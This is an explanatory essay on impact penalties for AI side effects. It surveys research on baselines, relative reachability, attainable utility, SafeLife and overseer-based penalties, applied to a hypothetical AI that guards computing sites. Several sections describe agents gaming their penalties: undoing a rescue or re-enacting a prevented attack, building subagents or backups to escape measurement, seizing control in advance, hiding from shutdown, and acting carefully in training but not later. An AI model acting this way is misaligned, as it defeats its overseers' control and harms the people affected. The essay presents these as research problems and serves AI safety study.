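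Every action changes something, and small changes can grow. "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" gives the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The paper argues that this is still low impact, because many other small events could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast. The penalty R should therefore cover only differences that the AI can foresee.

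One of their candidates for R uses a very long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that with millions or billions of these variables, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is one complete set of values for the variables, then

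R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

If one combination of values has a 30% chance with the AI on and a 28% chance with it off, and no other combination differs by more, R is 0.02. However, a billion variables allow so many combinations that each may have a tiny probability whether the AI is on or off. The largest single difference could then be tiny even if the AI moved the world into completely different combinations. Adding up the absolute differences over all combinations would fix this.

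Another candidate measures how much it matters whether the AI is on. It takes a large collection of utility functions, ideally covering everything people might care about:

R = the largest value of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|.

Here u′ is any function in the collection, S is any set of other facts about the world, and E is the expected score. The AI has low impact if switching it on barely changes the expected score for health, wealth, wildlife and everything else in the collection.

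A third possible measure of an AI's impact is how easily someone could later detect that it had been on. A 19th-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact. Suppose an observer fifty years from now receives random pieces of information about the world until the evidence favours "the AI was on" or "the AI was off" by more than ten to one. The less information the observer needs, the greater the AI's impact.

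If the penalty weight μ is high enough, the AI does nothing. To get useful work from it, its developers could start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that they might lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach a dangerous value on the next step. There might be no safe range, since news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

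They also suggest dividing the work between AIs. In their example, people want to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, works out the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, works out the vertical one. Each AI's objective covers only the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. Because both are actually on, the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can move around and see each other, because each would then observe that the other is on, which it has to treat as false. A guard that watches 10,000 computing sites would almost certainly notice a second guard.

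The paper contains no experiments. Its penalty depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so an AI that altered the part of itself that makes those estimates could also alter the penalty.

### What to compare the world with

Krakovna and colleagues, a group at the AI company DeepMind, made the subject easier to study by splitting every impact measure into two choices. One is the baseline, the state of the world to compare against. The other is the deviation measure, which gives the size of the difference. At each step the agent receives

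r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if the agent is the only thing that causes change, but otherwise it can give the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Similarly, a guard that starts work on 1 January would have a reason to stop companies from going out of business or replacing their servers afterwards, because each of these changes would count as a deviation.

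The developers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for letting that happen. But this baseline also counts the lasting results of the task as side effects. An agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt is still penalised because the vase is whole, so it may put the vase back on the belt once it has the reward.

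The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised only once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. A simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty. The remedy is to simulate what follows from the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent inactive in both simulations, and compare the results.

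This still depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the penalty is measured against the crash.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found another fault in the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the damage. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it gets no credit for closing the door. They therefore recommended comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, a baseline that most of them had argued against two years earlier. This baseline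 gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it can also lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### Counting lost options

Once there is a baseline, the next choice is how to measure the distance from it. An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back there. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y, and let γ be a number slightly below 1. The reachability of y from x is

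R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ under any plan.

With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state 100 steps away about 0.37. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), which is 0 if the agent is at the baseline and 1 if it can never return to it.

An agent that can never return pays the full penalty of 1 whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. If its task requires one irreversible action, further damage costs nothing. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to correct this, considers every possible state of the environment:

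d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. For each x, the formula calculates how much less reachable x is from the actual state than from the baseline, counting any gain as 0. The result is the average loss of reachability.

The correction is only partial. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, each whole or broken, and the agent can break them but not mend them. If γ = 1, each arrangement is either reachable or unreachable. Breaking one vase rules out the half of all arrangements in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 for two broken vases and about 0.999 for ten. Breaking the remaining 90 adds less than 0.001 in total. An agent whose task requires great damage would again have little reason to avoid doing more. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight than others,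 which could help if the developers know which states matter.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation considers which goals an agent can achieve, instead of which states it can reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that serious damage interferes with many different goals. If a factory's expensive equipment can make several kinds of widget, breaking it makes all of them harder to produce. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve a range of goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers intended, even if nobody has specified it.

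The designers supply n auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. In the version by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's score is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the average change in the auxiliary goals, with gains and losses both counted as positive.

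Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 4 if the agent does nothing. The agent can take action A or action B, λ is 1, and doing nothing earns no task reward.

| Choice | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Average change | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action A | 9 | 4 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Action B | 2 | 12 | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 | 7 | −1 |

B earns more for the task, but the agent chooses A because B has larger side effects. This choice depends on the weight λ. A scores higher than B when λ is above about 0.27, and doing nothing scores higher than both once λ exceeds 10. The useful range is wide here because A's penalty is small. If A changed the goals by 4 on average, the agent would do nothing once λ passed 1.25.

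The absolute value also matters, because without it the loss of 8 and the gain of 8 would cancel out and B would look harmless. Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, would give B a penalty of 4 and a score of 3, so A would still win in this case.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gains in its ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, for a safety reason. Suppose an agent expects people to switch it off unless it hides. Hiding would leave it far better able to pursue almost any goal than being off would. A measure that counts only losses gives hiding no penalty, while one that counts absolute change gives it a large penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder the agent from making improvements that people want.

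The 2019 formula adds up the changes instead of averaging them, then divides by the total value of the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing. In the example that total is 14, so the penalties become 1/14 for A and 16/14 for B. With λ at 1, B now scores about 5.86 and A about 4.93, and λ has to exceed about 1.87 before the agent prefers A. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only together with the exact formula that uses it.

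The measure records what the agent could achieve, which differs from what other people could achieve. If a guard deletes a hospital's records, the penalty rises only if some auxiliary goal needs those records. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on related jobs first and using those as auxiliary goals. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets would then be penalised for affecting the vases, the floor or the machinery. A guard could similarly learn to restore backups and keep services running before it learned to isolate anything.

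### Rewarding future tasks

The future-task method gives a reason for preserving options. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. A broken vase is a problem for an agent whose next job is to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown second task:

extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

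F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s. Each task is to reach one particular state, so Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to reach it. β is the weight, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the method would reduce to a reward for reversibility.

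In this basic form the agent would take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because a later task might involve the food. The remedy is to add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one receives its reward only when both have finished. If everything is predictable, and the real and reference agents need n and n′ steps, the value is

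Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reference agent needs 3 steps to complete a task. A real agent that needs 5 steps gets 0.59, which penalises it for having made the task harder. One that needs a single step gets 0.73, the same as if it had needed 3, because it has to wait for the reference agent to finish. If the person eats the food while the reference agent stands by, the reference agent can never complete a task involving that food, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food.

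Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some behaviour earns more of the extra reward than doing nothing does. They prove that the version with the reference agent gives no such incentive in a deterministic environment, where there are no chance events. In that setting, it also produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The proof does not cover a guard's environment, which is full of chance events and adversaries.

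### Tests in gridworlds

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these measures on small boards of squares, known as gridworlds. The agents learned by trial and error, and each board had an obvious harmful shortcut or temptation.

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents on the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. They trained agents for 10,000 rounds with each combination of baseline and measure and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the best behaviour as 1 and the harmful behaviour as 0.

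In the box room, the agent without a penalty scored 0, as did every agent whose penalty measured only whether it could return to the baseline. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. With the starting-state baseline, they scored 0 in the restaurant because they took the sushi. The agent without a penalty scored 0.8 there, so a badly chosen penalty was worse than none. With the stepwise baseline, agents using either measure did well on all three boards.

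These scores are flattering in that, for each penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, including safety. A guard's developers could not choose a weight this way, because they would not have a complete measure of the guard's true performance.

Turner and colleagues used five boards, each with a different behaviour for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random. All the agents except the ordinary learner and the one "without a model" could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

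| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
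| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The full version combines the stepwise baseline with absolute change, and every agent that lacked either feature failed at least one test. The comparison with relative reachability provides little evidence about whether to measure effects on goals or on states, because that agent also used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices.

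More surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, even though none of them described the vase or the person. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others. That is plausible on a board where an irreversible mistake prevents the agent from doing much of what it otherwise could, but less certain in a world where seriously harming one person may not affect its ability to achieve most goals.

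The future-task experiments in 2020 showed that exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and has an incentive to push boxes against walls. The exact method with a reference agent caused no side effects or interference on any board where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values could handle that puzzle and averaged 1.04 side effects per round, compared with 3 for an agent given no extra reward. In the restaurant, the neural network method interfered 0.05 times per round when it used a reference agent and 0.64 times when it did not.

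### SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observes that work on side effects had generally stayed in simple gridworlds, where an agent can often store a separate value for every situation. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley tried to move beyond these with SafeLife, an environment built on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, an empty grid cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Under these rules, a small disturbance can later become a large one.

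The agent moves around a 26 × 26 board, adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each living cell it creates in a blue area and one point for each red cell it removes. Fragile green patterns lie among these targets and have no effect on its reward. The test is whether the agent learns to leave them alone without being told to. Wainwright and Eckersley say that developers must not train an agent with a penalty specific to green cells, because it would then learn to pass the test rather than to avoid side effects in general.

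The damage score compares the board 1,000 steps after the agent finishes with an untouched copy that has run for the same time. It measures how far, on average, the green cells would have to move to turn one board into the other, so an agent that does no damage scores 0.

In this environment, agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method, and no safety penalty became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as they stopped blundering about, and then stayed level while their skill kept improving.

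A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped a little on static boards, but safety remained poor. Larger penalties made the agents inactive. On boards with spawners, which create new cells at random, an agent with this penalty would destroy the spawners to keep the board from changing.

Turner and colleagues then tried attainable utility on SafeLife. They could not calculate values for billions of states, so they let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the board into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agents trained for five million steps in most tasks and six million in one. The table compares these agents with PPO agents that had no penalty.

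| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy boards | higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns, easy boards | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

The attainable utility penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks and clearly reduced reward in only one. The simpler penalty for changed cells prevented more damage on two of the three boards without spawners, but it reduced reward more, and agents using it usually earned nothing near spawners. The attainable utility penalty worked better where the world kept changing by itself, as it would for a guard.

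However, Turner and colleagues tested these agents on the same eight boards they had trained on. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to rise with the number of boards, although they stayed below PPO's even when every round used a new board. At a high enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. The best result in the table still leaves 28% of the damage, which might be acceptable when green cells are damaged but would not be if hospitals were.

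### From game boards to language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text and acts by writing text, running programs or choosing from a menu. Nobody can list all the states of a company's network or calculate the best possible reward for each auxiliary goal after every command. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces those reward calculations.

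In their method, called Calibrated Collective Oversight, other models act as overseers and give each possible action a score. One might rate honesty and another the risk of harm. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own rating of how useful the action is. The penalty, λΔ, is large if the overseers' scores for the action differ a lot from their scores for the baseline. The overseers do not have to agree on what is best.

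The method also adjusts the weight during use, where earlier researchers had fixed it or searched for it by trial and error. The user sets a target α for the average rate of violations. After each step,

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, which is why the rate settles near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe, that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from it, and that someone observes every violation.

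They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that offer rewards for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, were the overseers. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
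| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to the targets. With a 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight, and the 1.5-point difference was well within the variation between runs. With a 5% target, its reward was about a quarter lower. Overman and Bayati also tested a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to add security flaws, with weaker models reviewing its work. The rate of flawed work again stayed near the target, but the agent solved fewer problems than without oversight.

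This keeps less of the original idea than the formulas suggest. Attainable utility measures a change in what is possible in the world, whereas the new penalty measures a change in the opinions of other models. If the overseers fail to notice a side effect, the agent receives almost no penalty for it. The games also have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline in each situation was the action that further calls to Sonnet judged to have the fewest ethical violations. The experiment therefore needed a judge of bad effects from the start, although impact measures were appealing because they might not need one.

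A guard would also need violations to learn from, because the weight λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions. Even for ordinary mistakes, a 5% target would let a guard that isolates five sites a day wrongly cut off one site every four days. With a target of zero, λ would rise after every mistake and never fall, so after enough mistakes the guard would do nothing.

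## Why preventing a catastrophe confuses an impact penalty

An impact penalty penalizes an agent for the changes it makes, and preventing a catastrophe is a very large change. If an attack would have wrecked hospitals, power grids and banks, stopping it leaves them all in a different condition than they would otherwise have been in. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that a pivotal act has a vast impact on all the galaxies that a hostile AI would otherwise have consumed. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise accept that, in their example of an asteroid heading for Earth, a single low-impact AI would not aim the laser needed to deflect it.

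### One attack, three baselines

The following example is constructed, and its numbers describe no real system. Suppose 1,000 features describe the world. Over the next month, ordinary life will alter 200 of them, as people move house and companies open and close. A malicious AI is about to launch an attack that would alter 600 others. Another 50 features describe computing sites, and the remaining 150 stay the same whatever happens. The guard has three options:

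- Idle: the attack goes ahead.
- Quarantine the site that hosts the malicious AI: this stops the attack and alters 1 site feature.
- Lock everything down: this stops the attack and ordinary life as well, and alters all 50 site features.

The penalty is the number of features that differ from the baseline.

| Baseline | Idle | Quarantine | Lockdown | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The month if the guard does nothing | 0 | 601 | 850 | Idle |
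| The starting state | 800 | 201 | 50 | Lockdown |
| The month without the attack | 600 | 1 | 250 | Quarantine |

Measured against inaction, quarantine scores 601 because it prevents 600 changes and makes one. Lockdown scores 850 because it prevents the same 600 changes, prevents another 200 that are part of ordinary life, and alters 50 sites. Almost anyone would choose quarantine, but it has the best score only under the last baseline.

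The developers could keep the inaction baseline and offer a reward big enough to outweigh the penalty. At one point per feature, any reward above 601 makes the guard act, and it then prefers quarantine to lockdown. The trouble starts if quarantine might fail. Suppose it works 90% of the time, lockdown always works, and a failed quarantine lets the whole attack through. With a reward of W points, the expected scores are

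quarantine: 0.9 × (W − 601) − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9W − 541

lockdown: W − 850.

Lockdown scores higher than quarantine once W exceeds 3,090. If quarantine works only half the time, that threshold falls to 1,098. The developers have to choose W before they know how reliable the quarantine will be, and people who fear a catastrophe will tend to choose a large number.

A fixed cap on impact has a different fault. The cap must be at least 601 for the guard to stop the attack, but on a day with no attack, a cap that high would let the guard alter 601 features of ordinary life.

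Inaction may also be a poor standard of safety, as it was for the agent on the winding road. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that even inaction from the start is unsafe if the AI takes over a car that is already moving. Similarly, if a guard replaces a company's security staff, inaction means nobody is watching the network. The baseline then includes all the break-ins that the staff would have stopped, and the guard is penalized for stopping them.

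The baseline without the attack gives the right answer because the developers have already said which changes are bad. Somebody has to define the attack, which raises all the difficulties of defining the threat, and the penalty gives the guard an incentive to act on any mistake in the definition. Suppose the definition wrongly includes a lawful company's new AI product, which accounts for 20 of the 200 ordinary changes. Quarantining only the malicious site now gives a penalty of 21, while quarantining the company's site as well gives a penalty of 2, so the guard would shut the company down to reduce its measured side effects.

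### Undoing the rescue, or freezing the world

Under the inaction baseline, a fourth plan scores higher than all the others. The guard quarantines the site, collects its reward, and then makes the 600 changes the attack would have made. Only the site feature differs from the baseline, so the penalty is 1. With a reward of just 10 points, this plan scores 9, idling scores 0, and quarantining the site without making the changes scores −591.

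This is offsetting, which the conveyor-belt experiments showed on a small scale with a vase. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate where it was. The page also describes the guard's case, in which an AI that has lowered the chance of a hostile AI might release randomly generated AIs to raise that chance again.

Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should be free to undo the steps it took towards its task but not the results of the task. For example, a guard should reconnect a quarantined site when the danger is over but should not restore the malicious AI that ran there. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. Lindner and colleagues also object that its simulation has the agent take one action and then stay inactive. A guard that meant to isolate a site for an hour would therefore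 be penalized as if the isolation were permanent.

Krakovna's group proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with completing the task. Many tasks have no single state in which they are complete. An agent that still earns a reward after finishing also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. All three objections apply to a guard on a year-long watch, and the last is the most serious because the guard would earn a reward for every safe day it remained switched on.

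Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing from the start of that period. With a period of one day, a guard would reconnect a site by the evening, but in December it would have no reason to reverse something it did in January that people may have relied on since. The compromise limits the damage from offsetting but doesn't rule it out, because a guard could still stop an attack at noon and carry it out at six.

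The starting-state baseline causes the opposite problem, an incentive for stasis. Lockdown comes out best in the table because a frozen world stays close to its starting state. An inaction baseline can also produce stasis. Arbital describes an AI that edits its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted. It also describes one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in the state it would have been in without the AI.

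The incentive can also build up across tasks, because an agent has a lower measured impact in a world it already controls. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI uses microscopic machines to paint cars, and the machines also quietly set up a weather-control system. The AI's next task will then disturb the weather less, although the system doesn't lower the impact of the painting. Similarly, a guard might take control of the traffic between sites in January so that its quarantines in February have smaller and more predictable effects.

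### Counting only lost options

The penalty could count only the options that people or the agent lose, as relative reachability does. In the constructed example, suppose each of the attack's 600 changes would destroy one option. Stopping the attack then keeps 600 options open, and the formula counts that gain as zero. If lockdown removes the 200 options of ordinary life and 50 more at the sites, the penalties relative to inaction become 0 for idling, 1 for quarantine and 250 for lockdown. A reward of 2 points would then be enough to make the agent choose quarantine. This change improves the penalty for an attack that is already under way.

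However, much of a guard's work is to close options before anyone uses them. It has to remove the ability to steal a powerful model, to rent thousands of machines for an attack or to release a hostile system. The formula counts each removed ability as a loss and can't distinguish it from the loss of a hospital's booking system. The guard would choose the plan that closes the fewest options, whatever those options were for.

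Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is harmless oxygen or toxic. The AI may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it poisonous, over one that produces more waste but no poison. No weight on the penalty fixes this, because the AI shuts down the plant if the weight is high and releases the poison if it is low. Penalizing toxic waste more heavily would work, but someone would have to specify what is toxic. Someone would likewise have to specify which options matter if the penalty relied on a list of them.

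Ignoring gains also lets the agent acquire power. Naiff and Goel point out that a sufficiently powerful agent can take drastic actions and still reach almost any other state, so the formula registers few losses. Attainable utility preservation counts gains as well, partly for this reason.

### Subagents and backups

Counting gains opens a different loophole, because the agent can build or direct another agent, called a subagent. Attainable utility and relative reachability both measure what one particular agent can do. Naiff and Goel summarise Armstrong's 2020 argument that building a subagent lets an agent escape a penalty on gained abilities but not one on lost abilities.

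Suppose the guard wants control of all 10,000 sites. Taking control directly would greatly increase its abilities and incur a large penalty. Instead, the guard writes an independent program that takes control of the sites. The guard's penalty is small because it can do no more than before. This works only if the program does not take orders from the guard. If it did, the program's powers would count as the guard's own. A rule against building AI systems would not fully solve this problem, because the guard could persuade a person to do the same work.

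A penalty on facts about the world avoids this loophole, because it applies no matter which agent changed them. But backups cause a problem if the penalty compares the world with what would happen if the agent did nothing. Sensible developers would want a second guard in case the first fails. Each guard then works out that if it did nothing, the other would do the job in almost exactly the same way, so each concludes that it has almost no impact.

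This would help with a quarantine, because each guard's penalty falls from 601 to about 0 and both are willing to act. But if both plan a lockdown, each penalty also falls, from 850 to about 0. The penalty no longer deters the guards from anything that each would have done without the other.

Arbital, which credits Armstrong with noticing the problem, adds that an agent might build its own backup. During the first task, the pair does only what the agent would have done alone, so the backup seems to add no impact. From the next task on, neither is penalized. The developers could penalize the agent for the backup's effect on later tasks. But if the agent considers its impact across tasks, it again has a reason to take control of the weather in advance.

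Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They describe this as a patch for one issue and do not claim it makes the approach safe. It also has a practical drawback for guards, since two guards that are each allowed to isolate five sites could isolate ten between them if neither takes the other into account.

### Exempting the intended effects

A more direct fix is to exempt the task's consequences from the penalty. The AI is then not penalized when people notice that their cars are pink, or when the world goes on existing because the guard stopped an attack.

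Arbital objects that this also exempts harmful consequences. If the AI paints the cars with pink machines that copy themselves, their spread across the countryside is a consequence of the painting too. If a guard stops a malicious AI by cutting the power to a whole district, the failure of the district's hospital is a consequence of the guard's success. People don't want these effects, and that distinguishes them from people noticing the colour of their cars. If the developers have to teach the AI that difference, they lose the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

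Perhaps the AI could exempt from the penalty only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice it, and very few lead to machines eating bystanders. Arbital's counterexample is an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown releases some. Similarly, if most ways of stopping an attack caused a network outage, the rule would exempt the outage and give the guard no reason to avoid one. Nobody has a rigorous way of counting the "ways" either.

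Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. The designers mark the goal, and the agent may not interfere with anything the goal causes, though it may undo everything else. An agent that has rescued the vase could close the door behind it but could not put the vase back on the belt. This rule prevents bad offsetting when the task has one clear goal state. Extending it to tasks where the agent earns rewards over time, such as keeping watch, is an open problem. The rule would also stop the agent from undoing harm that achieving the goal causes. If the malicious AI had been running a city's water pumps, shutting it down would stop the pumps, and the guard could not restart them.

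Armstrong and Levinstein have an ingenious proposal that may suit a guard better. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick replaces its advice if the AI is off. A year later, people announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. Call a favourable announcement A. The AI then compares the world only under the condition that A happens:

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X, A) − P(V | ¬X, A)|.

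As before, X means that the AI is on, and V is one complete set of facts about the world. The AI incurs a penalty for any difference between a world in which its advice worked and a world in which a random pick happened to work. It incurs no penalty when people get rich, since that happens in both worlds, but taking over the stock exchange would incur a large one.

For a guard, A could be the announcement that the year ended without an AI catastrophe. The guard would then compare a safe year with it switched on to a safe year with it switched off. This gives nearly the same result as the best row of the table. The principal also only has to recognise a catastrophe afterwards, which is much easier than defining every attack in advance.

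However, this approach works only if a safe year without the guard is reasonably likely. The chance in the random stock example is one in a thousand, which Armstrong and Levinstein seem to find acceptable. But if a catastrophe were almost certain without the guard, the few safe years might be very strange, perhaps ones in which governments shut down every network in time. A lockdown would look normal by comparison, so the penalty would favour it again. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that giving the AI the goal of making A happen would be very dangerous. A guard with that goal could take over the office that makes the announcement, so its task still needs a separate definition.

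Naiff and Goel approach the trade-off differently, suggesting that an agent should avoid actions with a high impact and a low or very uncertain value. Their example is restraining a person who the model believes might commit a crime. The rule would let a guard stop a confirmed attack but prevent it from acting on a hunch. This is sensible, since only about one alarm in eleven was correct after the first test in the earlier example. The rule also requires an estimate of value, so the designer still has to work out what people want.

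### When every action scores the maximum

Every action affects everything else at least slightly. Even moving a thumb makes a tiny change to the gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy. If we measure impact by the number of things an agent affects, every action has the maximum impact.

In the constructed example, suppose that the penalty is 0 for idling and 1,000 for every other action. The guard does nothing until the reward for acting exceeds 1,000 points. After that it acts, but the penalty gives it no reason to prefer a quarantine to a hurricane that destroys the data centre. Arbital calls this permissiveness inside chaotic systems. The guard will change next year's weather whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from changing the weather in a way that helps its task.

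This gets worse as the agent gets smarter. A simple agent models only a few of the links between its actions and the world, so most actions seem to have small effects and the penalty works as intended. Once the agent learns that everything is connected, all the scores rise to the maximum. The agent could therefore behave carefully throughout training and lose all restraint later, when people might no longer be able to switch it off. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend limiting the agent's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

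They point out that it matters a great deal if ordinary actions, such as moving, have chaotic effects, because the agent then can't do anything useful. It matters less for unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, since preventing these rarely interferes with normal work. This distinction is little help to a guard, whose work consists largely of unusual actions.

The main remedy is still Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, so that only foreseeable effects count. Lindner and colleagues also favoured it, but in 2021 they knew of no working method based on it. Yudkowsky worries that the agent might then release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill ten people in a city of a million. Each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.00001, so a penalty based on the largest change to any one person would be tiny. A penalty that adds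 up the changes, as with the long list of facts about the world, would reflect all ten expected deaths.

A penalty can also grow too quickly. Yudkowsky recalls seeing one on a whiteboard in the form X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero. An agent with this penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. If a penalty ten times as large is only half as likely, it adds five times as much to the expected penalty. A guard would neglect likely attacks to deal with the most far-fetched ones.

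### Letting the measure choose the questions

If nobody can write a penalty that allows the right large effects, an impact measure may still help the principal decide what to check. Arbital proposes that the AI list all the large effects of its plan, sorted by size, so that nothing large happens without the operators' knowledge. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that a high impact score should prompt the agent to ask for guidance. The principal would see that a lockdown halts ordinary life and would reject it.

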